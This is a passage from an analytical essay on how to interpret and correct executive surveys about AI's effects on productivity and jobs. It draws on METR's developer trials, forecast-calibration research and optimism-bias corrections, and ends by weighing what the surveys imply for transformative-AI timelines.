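The last row suggests that the two groups nearly agree about how much AI will increase their firms' sales, but they disagree about how many people the firms will need.

Executives' and employees' forecasts for jobs differ by 1.7 points, so if both groups are describing similar firms, at least one is wrong by 0.85 points or more. Executives have better information, because they decide whom to hire. But they have also tended to expect cuts that didn't come, as in PwC's and McKinsey's surveys. Employees usually can't see hiring plans, and they have a reason to hope for the best. A result between the two forecasts would not be surprising.

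The employees were also more positive about the past three years, reporting that AI had moderately raised both productivity and employment. They used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, compared with 1.7 for American executives, so greater use explains little of the difference in their views.

No published survey seems to ask both managers and their own staff how much time AI saves on the same work. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the staff who use the tools, because managers and researchers are closer to decisions about what AI is worth paying for. This is a reasonable hunch, but a manager who chose the tool may want it to look good.

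Workers' estimates of time saved are hard to interpret too. Epoch AI, a research institute, found no consistent relationship between how much time workers said they saved and how much they edited AI's output. One would expect people who edit more to save less time, unless they also use AI for bigger jobs.

A survey of executives of different ranks may report more benefits so far and fewer expected job cuts than a survey of chief executives. If the mix of job titles changed between two rounds of a survey, that may explain some of the change in the answers. Reports that include a table of job titles often put it at the back.

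### Feeling faster and being faster

The best evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from a METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

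| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed 80, but the true average was 119. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 19 minutes instead of 43.

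For surveys, the estimate made after the study matters most, because executives who report what AI has done for their firms are also looking back. Hindsight hardly helped the programmers, whose estimate changed by only 4 points after they had done the work.

The measured times also came from the programmers, who recorded how long each task took. Their records showed the opposite of their overall impression. The mistake was easy to make because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Executives have the same difficulty judging a whole firm, and they have no researcher randomly assigning which tasks use AI.

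The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. The projects had unusually high standards, the programmers already knew the code well, and only 44% of them had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the study. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that better models won't help in this one.

Better models seem to have helped. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning group and 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include zero.

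METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One person finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, estimates a speed-up of 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and people, compared with 6% overall in METR's data. Its assumptions lean towards a large effect, so 20% is closer to a generous estimate than a best guess.

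AI has improved a great deal since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, though this comparison doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

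It would therefore be wrong to quote the 19% slowdown as AI's effect on programmers today. It is unclear whether the gap between AI's perceived and measured effects outlasted the slowdown. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same measure from the same people.

Impressions can also mislead because doing a task faster may add little value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said AI made tasks three times as fast but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Both answers can be true. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. In a separate analysis of seven of its own staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by between 1.5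 and 13 times, and treated this as a loose upper limit on the real gain.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people in the survey claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates, possibly too far.

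Some of the difference between how much faster work feels and company results is real, because time saved on one step can be lost at the next. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI raised software output by less than it raised coding productivity. With AI agents, the delay came when colleagues had to check the code, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

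Perception errors should therefore inflate answers about speed, time saved and personal productivity more than answers about sales or profit. That fits the gap between the American finance chiefs' stated and implied gains, though delay could also explain it. When a headline reports hours saved, it helps to check whether anyone timed the work.

### Good forecasts of sales, bad forecasts of the stock market

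Executives have a respectable record of forecasting ordinary business. *Surveying business uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2022) describes an Atlanta Fed survey in which panel members choose five possible outcomes for their own firm's growth and give each a probability. In the working-paper version, firms' expectations were highly predictive of their later growth. Executives who said they were less certain also made larger errors, so they had some idea of how reliable their forecasts were.

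The forecasts are less accurate as exact numbers. In *Firm Data on AI*, firms that expected 10 points more employment growth than others had about 4.7 points more. The fraction was nearly the same for sales.

The stock market gives a much worse picture. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 executives' forecasts of market returns over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, they needed to be nearly three times as wide:

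1.28 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.7

The two numbers on the left are how many standard deviations on either side of the average cover 80% and 36% of outcomes. The 13,300 forecasts amount to far fewer than 13,300 independent tests, because all forecasts made at the same time are checked against the same market return.

These findings are compatible. Suppose one executive gives a range of plus or minus 2 points and another gives plus or minus 4, when well-calibrated ranges would be plus or minus 6 and 12. The second executive is right to be less certain than the first, but both give ranges a third as wide as they should be.

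Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave overly narrow ranges when forecasting the stock market made similar mistakes about their own firms. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, they say the ranges for firms' own projects were also too narrow.

Whether forecasting AI is more like forecasting sales or the stock market depends on the question. Predicting a firm's use of AI in six months is like predicting next year's sales, because managers control much of the outcome, have recent experience to go on, and soon find out whether they were right. As this would suggest, the BTOS forecasts have been fairly accurate.

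AI's effect on productivity over three years is more like the stock market, because it depends on models that nobody has built yet and on what competitors do with them. Unlike investors, though, executives don't find out whether their forecasts were right. Ben-David and colleagues also found that executives' forecast ranges were least accurate when uncertainty was high, as it is with AI.

Executives who forecast accurately in normal years may still miss a sudden change. Baslandze and colleagues note that finance chiefs' sales forecasts missed the strong recovery of 2021. If AI causes a similarly sudden change, finance chiefs could miss that too.

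Asking more executives does not solve this, because some of their error is shared. Suppose each executive's forecast has a personal error with a standard deviation of 5 points, plus a shared error of 2 points because everyone has misjudged the next generation of AI. With 6,000 respondents, the typical error of the average is:

√(2² + 5² ÷ 6,000) ≈ 2.0 points

Averaging the executives' answers removes almost all of their individual errors but none of the error they share. Yotzov and colleagues report 90% confidence intervals around their averages, but these cover only sampling error. They asked executives to pick a single range for AI's effect, without giving probabilities, so nobody can test whether the executives were overconfident.

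Overconfidence makes forecasts seem more certain than is warranted, whether they are too high or too low. Optimism is a separate error, which makes forecasts too high. Forecasts of AI's effects so far seem to have been too optimistic, while the record for adoption is mixed. The least trustworthy forecasts give a single number, with no range, for AI's effects several years ahead.

### What the publisher sells

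Consultancies earn money when companies worry about AI, which is a reason to suspect their numbers. But PwC and McKinsey have both published disappointing results, which they would be unlikely to do if they were simply trying to make AI look as profitable as possible.

Disappointing survey results are weaker evidence of a consultancy's neutrality than they seem, because they can also help it sell advice. A company that has spent heavily on AI without a return may well have more reason to hire a consultant than one whose AI already makes money. McKinsey and KPMG both contrast a few leaders with everyone else, which suits a consultancy's commercial interests but could also be true.

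Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* shows how framing can affect a survey's conclusions. Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, sorted respondents by their ability with AI and by how prepared their organisations were, and summed up the result as "Workers are ready. Their organizations aren't." The measure of ability includes how confidently people say they direct AI and judge its work. Microsoft could have summarised much the same answers as "People who use AI think they are good at it", but that would have put less pressure on employers to catch up.

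Commercial interest can't explain most of the differences between surveys. PwC and BCG both sell advice on AI, so their interests are much the same, yet the share of chief executives seeing benefits was about twice as high in BCG's survey. That gap must come mainly from other things, such as what each firm counted as a benefit. A central bank could provide a better test for commercial bias by putting McKinsey's or PwC's exact questions to its own panel. If the answers matched, the numbers would be sound, and any remaining bias would be in the choice of questions and the publisher's description of the results.

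A company doesn't always have an interest in reporting large numbers. A large speed-up in AI research is good publicity, but in a risk report it is a danger. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that the company's survey about the use of its model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to them.

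The available evidence suggests that publishers' interests affect the framing more than the percentages. But framing includes the choice of what to measure, which can change a headline figure by tens of percentage points even if every respondent gives the same answers. Omissions are harder to spot than slogans. PwC's chart of predictions and results omitted headcount, and a reader had to look up the previous year's report to see what was missing.

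## How to correct a survey figure before using it

A new forecast can't be scored yet, so the best guide to its likely error is how similar forecasts turned out. Someone who has to use a new survey tomorrow can follow five steps:

1. Classify the answer as present use, an attributed effect or an expectation. The steps below are for expectations.
2. Find past forecasts of the same thing over a similar period, and leave out any where the question changed in between.
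3. Multiply the expected change by the realisation ratio of those forecasts.
4. Widen the range to cover how much the past ratios varied.
5. Write down when the forecast falls due and which later question will settle it.

With B as today's value and F as the survey's forecast, the third step is:

corrected forecast = B + ratio × (F − B)

Skipping the check on wording can make the correction badly wrong. If firms had forecast a rise in AI use from 10% to 12% just before the Census Bureau's new question lifted the measured rate to 17%, the measured rise would be 3.5 times the forecast rise. Anyone who used that ratio to correct the next forecast would more than triple the predicted rise.

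### Reference-class forecasting

This method is called reference-class forecasting. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) defines it as predicting the outcome of a planned action from the actual outcomes of similar ones. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that people underestimate costs, delays and risks because they pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out.

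An executive who forecasts from her own firm's software, staff and plans is taking the *inside view*, while someone taking the *outside view* sets those details aside and looks up how such forecasts have usually turned out.

In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) turned the idea into a routine for British roads and railways. Planners choose a class of past projects, work out how far each went over budget, and decide how much risk of overspending they can accept. For a motorway estimated at £100 million, they add 15% if they accept an even chance of going over budget, and 32% if they want to cut that chance to one in five. The smaller addition suits someone who funds many projects and can use savings on one to cover overruns on another.

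Flyvbjerg wanted at least 10 past projects in a class. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) treats fewer than 20 as too few. Executives' forecasts of what AI will do for their own firms don't reach either number. PwC's four pairs of forecasts and outcomes all come from the same two surveys, and McKinsey adds only one pair, about jobs, so any correction based on them is rough.

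### The British Treasury's adjustments

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) requires British officials to correct for optimism before they spend public money. They raise their estimates of cost and time, lower their estimates of benefits, and base the adjustments on their own organisation's past errors. Officials without such a record can use the percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

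| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% to 24% | 1% to 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4% to 51% | 2% to 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% to 44% | 1% to 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6% to 66% | 3% to 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10% to 200% | 10% to 54% |

The upper figures are average past overruns at an early stage of planning, not worst cases. Officials start with them, so a £100 million software system starts with a budget of £300 million. They lower the adjustment as they deal with the causes of overruns. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million engineering project starts with £66 million added. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a £30 million risk, and the adjustment falls to £36 million.

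The same principle makes sense for AI. A survey answer from a firm that has trained its staff and measured the savings in a pilot deserves a smaller discount than one from a firm that has only announced a plan.

Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend percentage corrections for benefits, which include productivity gains. The Treasury suggests calculating how far the benefits could fall before the project stops being worthwhile. If an AI investment pays off only when productivity rises by at least 1%, an expected gain of 2.25% could fall to about 44% of the forecast before the decision changed. This calculation is often more useful than a corrected forecast because it may show that the exact correction doesn't affect the decision.

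In its 2014 guidance for local partnerships, the Greater Manchester Combined Authority cuts forecast benefits by 0% to 40%, depending on the quality of the evidence. It makes no cut for recent results from a British randomised trial and the full 40% cut for "uncorroborated expert judgement", a description that fits an executive's expectation of AI well. But the scale rests on an assumption the authority calls reasonable, that weaker evidence goes with more optimism, and the round percentages appear to be judgements too.

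The Department for Transport figures for IT projects come from the actual results of 211 projects. The median shortfall in benefits was zero and the average was 21%, but one project in five fell short by at least 85%. The document also prints the 21% once without its minus sign, so the average needs some caution. The range matters as much as the central figure, because a single discount would hide the fact that the typical forecast was about right while some projects failed severely.

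### A worked example

In November 2025, the American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 2.25% over three years. The forecast covers only what AI adds during those years, so the starting point is zero and the correction is a simple multiplication.

| Record used for the correction | Ratio | Corrected gain over three years | Gain per year |
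|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' recent forecasts of their own AI use, six months ahead | about 1 | 2.25% | 0.75 points |
| PwC's forecast of profits from generative AI, one year ahead | 0.74 | 1.67% | 0.56 points |
| The World Economic Forum's forecast of task automation, 2020 to 2023 | 0.12 | 0.27% | 0.09 points |

The last result is about the same as the gain American executives reported for the previous three years. Choosing 0.12 therefore means forecasting that AI will do no more for firms in the next three years than it did in the last three.

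Averaging the three ratios gives 0.62, and a corrected gain of 1.4%, but the ratios measure different things. Managers have far more control over whether their firms use AI than over how much it raises productivity. The average also depends on which ratios are included. Adding PwC's other three pairs raises it to 0.67, although two of them are about revenue and headcount and are weak evidence about productivity.

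PwC's forecast is the closest match in variable, because it also concerns AI's effect on a firm's results as judged by its executives. The Forum's forecast is the closest in time horizon, and no past forecast matches on both. The variable should take priority here because the Forum's ratio comes from a progress check two years before the deadline, the mix of companies surveyed changed, and the question covered all machines, not just AI.

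The best single figure is therefore about 1.7%, though it may be too high. The chief executives PwC surveyed were forecasting only one year ahead, while the Forum's four-year forecast from 2018 had a ratio of 0.38. PwC's ratio of 0.74 also compares numbers of CEOs, not amounts of profit, so using it here assumes that firms that gain will gain as much as they expected.

A reasonable low end for the range is 0.3%. The high end should be above the executives' own forecast, because firms have sometimes expected too little. Their forecast of AI use from April 2026 had a ratio of about 1.4, which would give a gain of 3.2%. The range of 0.3% to 3.2% is wide and isn't a confidence interval, but nobody knows enough to justify a narrower one. The figures for public projects fall within this range. Greater Manchester's 40% cut gives 1.35%, the average IT shortfall gives 1.8%, and the shortfall exceeded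 by one in five IT projects gives 0.3%.

In the central-bank panels, differences between firms in ordinary sales growth turned out about half as large as forecast. This is a reason to move an unusually hopeful firm's forecast towards the average, but not to halve every forecast, because it does not show whether the average itself is too high.

Forecasts of job cuts need a bigger discount. In PwC's surveys, the share of respondents who later reported AI-related cuts was 52% of the share who had expected them; in McKinsey's, it was 44%. Multiplying the 1.2% cut that American executives expect over three years by those ratios gives a cut of 0.5% to 0.6%.

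The corrected 1.7% is a forecast of what executives will *report*, because PwC's ratio compares expectations with later reports. Forecasting measured productivity would require a second ratio, between reported and measured gains, and no one has a good estimate of that ratio for whole firms.

The forecast can be checked in November 2028, when the survey's question about the past three years will cover exactly the forecast period. The survey runs every six months, so earlier rounds should give some indication. If the gains arrive steadily, American executives surveyed around the end of 2026 should report a gain over the past three years of about 0.9% if the original forecast is right, 0.7% if the corrected forecast is right, and less than 0.3% if the right ratio is 0.12. These differences should be large enough to distinguish the lowest forecast from the other two.

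The CFO Survey could soon supply a better ratio than PwC's. The finance chiefs it surveyed expected AI to raise labour productivity by 3.0% in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. If they report a 2.4% gain after the year ends, the ratio of reported to expected gains will be 0.8. That ratio would cover only one year, but it would be based on the size of the productivity gains.

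### When the correction makes things worse

A discount works only if the old error continues, and the early overestimates that Highfill and Samuels found in firms' forecasts of AI use did not last. Suppose a forecaster had learned the ratio of 0.65 from autumn 2023 and applied it in April 2026, when 19.8% of firms used AI and 23.0% expected to within six months:

19.8 + 0.65 × (23.0 − 19.8) = 21.9%

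The actual figure was 24.2%, so the correction nearly doubled the error, from 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis concludes that forecasters of AI's economic effects should account for the inconsistency of firms' expectations. This inconsistency is a better reason to use a wide range than to apply a fixed discount.

Some forecasts already look too low. Executives in the four countries expected the share of firms using AI to rise from 69% to 75% over three years, but in the British panel it had just risen by 10 points in less than one year. Discounting the expected six-point rise would probably make the forecast less accurate.

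The technology has also changed. For most of the three years after the Forum's 2020 survey, employers couldn't buy a chatbot that wrote usable text or code. Today's AI systems can do much more of an office worker's job, so a ratio of 0.12 may be far too low. Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the recent past is prone to major errors when AI is changing this quickly. Their warning also applies to extrapolating from past forecast errors.

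Survey figures still need a discount even though AI has improved, because executives in 2025 had seen the improvement and presumably raised their expectations. The old discount is too large only if AI's effects grow faster relative to expectations than they used to. Employers also said that skills gaps and resistance to change were holding back their businesses, and a better model doesn't fix those by itself. Still, a discount from the 2010s is weak evidence about the 2020s, and PwC's from 2024 is somewhat better.

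Multiplying by a positive ratio also can't correct a forecast that has the wrong sign. The programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down, so the ratio of actual to expected change was about −0.8.

Discounting some surveys but not others could also distort comparisons between them. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reports that Britain's actuarial institute objected to very large allowances because they distort comparisons between projects. If a reader discounted only the surveys with a published track record and took the rest at face value, PwC would look worse than its competitors because it had published the outcomes of its forecasts.

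The best protection against a mistaken discount is to keep both the original and the discounted forecast, score both against the actual outcomes, and drop the discount if the original is repeatedly more accurate.

### What to accept, discount and ignore

| Survey answer | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| A firm's present use of AI | Accept it, and quote the question, period and population |
| National AI use six months ahead, from firms' own plans | Accept it, give or take about 2 points, if the wording stays the same |
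| Share of executives expecting AI to raise revenue or profit within a year | Discount by about a quarter |
| Share expecting AI to cut jobs within a year | Discount by about half |
| Size of a productivity gain over three years | Discount by about a quarter, and allow for anything from almost no gain to somewhat more than forecast |
| AI "transforming" an industry, with no definition or date | Ignore |
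| Worldwide job totals scaled up from a few hundred employers | Ignore |
| Any forecast from a survey that doesn't disclose who answered | Ignore |

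## Whether these surveys should change transformative AI timelines

The figures in executive surveys describe existing firms over the next few years, whether or not they have been corrected. People still use them to argue about *timelines*, or forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, with some concluding that it is decades away and others that it is close.

### Do disappointing gains mean it is far off?

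The argument for long timelines runs like this:

1. Executives have reported smaller gains from AI than they had hoped for.
2. The gains were small because AI could not do enough useful work.
3. AI able to transform the economy would first produce large gains at ordinary firms.
4. Transformative AI is therefore far off.

The first premise holds for profits and job cuts in PwC's and McKinsey's surveys. The second is much weaker. A firm can gain little from a capable tool because its staff don't know how to use it or because nobody has adapted their work to it. The share of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with any profit stayed at 37% between 2025 and 2026, even though AI got much better. If weak AI had been the main obstacle, that share should have risen. It's possible that AI must pass some threshold of reliability before firms can profit from it, but in that case the small gains don't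 show how far away the threshold is.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a better case for slow change. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Electricity took decades to substantially raise factory productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

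They accept the third premise but not the second. If the gains are small because reorganisation is slow, they are weak evidence of how capable AI is or how fast it is improving.

Critics reject the third premise. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a leading AI company that automates its own research and builds AI far more capable than people before most of the economy has changed. A survey of 6,000 executives would probably miss this because it would happen at only one company, or perhaps three. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that professionals such as doctors and lawyers have been quick to use chatbots, even in work where one would expect caution.

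Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a brilliant AI in a data centre has not transformed anything yet, because it still needs factories, permits, clinical trials and customers. This is a good argument about the economy but a weaker one about society as a whole, because a new weapon or a loss of control over AI could transform society before most businesses had adapted to the technology.

The two camps later wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until much more general systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. So they mainly disagree about when those systems will arrive, and firms' profits up to 2026 can't settle that question.

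### Do modest expectations rule it out by 2028?

A narrower argument uses what executives expect instead of what they have seen:

1. Executives know their own firms better than anyone else does.
2. They expect AI to raise productivity by 1% to 2% over three years.
3. If a transformation were coming in that time, they would expect much more.
4. A transformation by the end of 2028 is therefore unlikely.

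The conclusion may well be right, but the survey behind it could not have produced a much higher number. The top answer in *Firm Data on AI* was "more than 5%", which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5%. If every executive had picked it, the average would have been 7.5% over three years, or about 2.4% a year. One common benchmark for transformative AI is economic growth of 30% a year, or about 120% over three years, which is 16 times the highest average the survey could report.

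The question about jobs has the same limit. A firm that planned to replace its entire staff with AI would count as cutting 7.5% of its jobs.

It matters how many executives reached the limit, though, and only 12% did on productivity. Another 25% expected a small rise, which counts as 2.5%. If *x* is the average gain that the top group had in mind, and the few firms that expected a fall are left out, then:

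average expected gain ≈ (12% × x) + (25% × 2.5)

| What the top group had in mind | Average across all firms |
|---|---|
| 7.5%, as the researchers assumed | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 12.6% |
| 1,000% | about 120% |

To match the 30% benchmark, the top group would have to expect sales per employee to rise elevenfold. The answer scale could therefore have missed a minority of executives who expect a drastic effect, but not a majority, because 60% expected no effect.

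A single answer also leaves out the less likely outcomes that executives consider possible. A chief executive might see a 90% chance that AI will have no effect on her firm and a 10% chance that it will double productivity. Her average expectation is a gain of 10%, but she will probably tick "no effect", the most likely outcome. If every executive thought and answered as she did, the survey would report an average gain of zero, even though they all saw a 10% chance that productivity would double. Arguments about timelines are mostly about chances like that one. The Atlanta Fed could ask its panel for probabilities about AI, as it does about sales.

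The third premise has another problem, which is that some of the firms that matter may not exist yet. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their samples leave out new firms and firms that have yet to open. They note that Americans have been starting businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate since 2021, and that the rate has risen further since early 2025. Suppose existing firms become 1.4% more productive, while new firms come to employ 5% of workers and are ten times as productive as the old average. Output per worker, starting from 1, becomes:

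(0.95 × 1.014) + (0.05 × 10) ≈ 1.46

Suppose that in three years existing firms become 1.4% more productive, while new firms account for 5% of all jobs and are ten times as productive as existing firms are today. Overall productivity would rise by 46%, but a perfectly accurate survey of existing firms would still report 1.4%. The tenfold advantage is hypothetical, and new firms rarely reach 5% of all jobs in three years, so leaving them out matters more for a forecast about 2035 than for one about 2028.

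These surveys are a modest reason to expect longer transformative AI timelines. Most executives are not preparing for AI to transform their own firms by 2028, and their plans affect how fast those firms can change. But executives have no special knowledge of what AI companies will release before then.

### Asking executives directly

Few surveys ask executives about transformative AI. The best-known exception polled 119 chief executives at a Yale summit in June 2023. According to CNN, 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, another 8% said within five, and 58% said it could never happen and that they were not worried.

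The wording of the question is enough to explain why the 42% seems to conflict with an expected productivity gain of 1.4%, although the two figures also come from different executives. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI *could* destroy humanity. If June 2028 passes without a catastrophe, the 8% who said five years will not have been wrong, because they said only that it could happen. The people at one summit are also not a representative sample of chief executives.

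The poll is evidence that many chief executives took the danger seriously, or at least were willing to say so at a conference. It gives no usable date or probability. A better question would be "What is the chance that output per worker in the United States will grow by more than 10% in any year before 2035?" Executives may answer it poorly, but their answers could be checked against the growth data.

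### Do rising expectations mean it is close?

People who expect transformative AI soon can use the surveys too:

1. Executives expect more from AI than they did a year ago.
2. Their expectations rose because they saw signs of faster progress that other people had missed.
3. Timelines should therefore be shorter.

The first premise is true in Britain, where executives came during 2025 to expect larger productivity gains and larger job cuts. They also had more experience with AI on which to base those expectations. Yotzov and colleagues report that the share of British respondents who never used AI at work fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, and that average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

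Using a chatbot for an hour or so a week teaches an executive what today's AI can do, but very little about how good AI will be in 2030. Executives also read the news, and Yotzov and colleagues note that coverage of AI and the economy has risen sharply since 2022. A forecaster who has already shortened her timeline because of the same articles, and shortens it again because executives are excited, is counting the same evidence twice. It makes more sense to look at AI progress directly.

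### AI research inside the AI companies

The most direct reason to expect faster progress is that AI now helps to build better AI. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no bottleneck. However, it understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

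The exact speed-up is uncertain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

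Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If better methods normally supply a share *a* of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, then doubling overall progress requires methods to improve faster by a factor of:

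1 + 1/a

The factor is 3 if methods supply half of normal progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. This is in line with Cotra's estimate of roughly 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With computing power unchanged, labour would have to speed up 4 to 9 times for research to speed up 2 to 3 times.

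Researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The result is sensitive to the assumed overall speed-up. If that is 1.4 instead of 2, the same formulas require researchers to be only about three times as fast, before allowing for harder ideas.

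The agreement with Anthropic's staff is also less reassuring than it looks, since people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. OpenAI's researchers gave an answer that implies a much smaller effect. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive:

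1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7

The figures of 1.7 and 12 are so far apart that neither deserves much weight, even though the companies and the questions differ and a researcher may have reasons other than speed to keep colleagues.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also measures the work agents do. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

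| Time the task would take a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October agents did better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success varied a lot by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

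Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The company also estimates, based partly on Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

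*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI data to argue against short timelines. Many forecasts extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time in METR's tests. In Naam's reconstruction, that method gives 26.7 hours for the best AI in September 2026. This is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's own work, where agents reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

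Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If no one can do a quarter of long tasks, even a perfect agent will succeed on only 75% of them and never reach 80%. But the gap is so large that impossible tasks probably don't explain all of it. Naam's point fits a caution from Epoch AI, which found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around 2024, but that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

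AI can be improving twice as fast on well-defined tasks and still be much less useful in messy work than its test scores suggest. The faster improvement should shorten timelines, though by less than the benchmarks alone would suggest. It is also much better evidence about timelines than a 0.4-point rise in what British executives expect.

The revenue of AI companies is another signal that doesn't depend on executives' opinions. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company's does. Revenue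 also reflects what customers are willing to pay, which may be more or less than what they gain.

### Experts and forecasters

AI researchers and professional forecasters think about these questions more than most executives do, but their record is not much better. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, a similar survey had put the date at 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date for automating every *occupation*, rather than every task, was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

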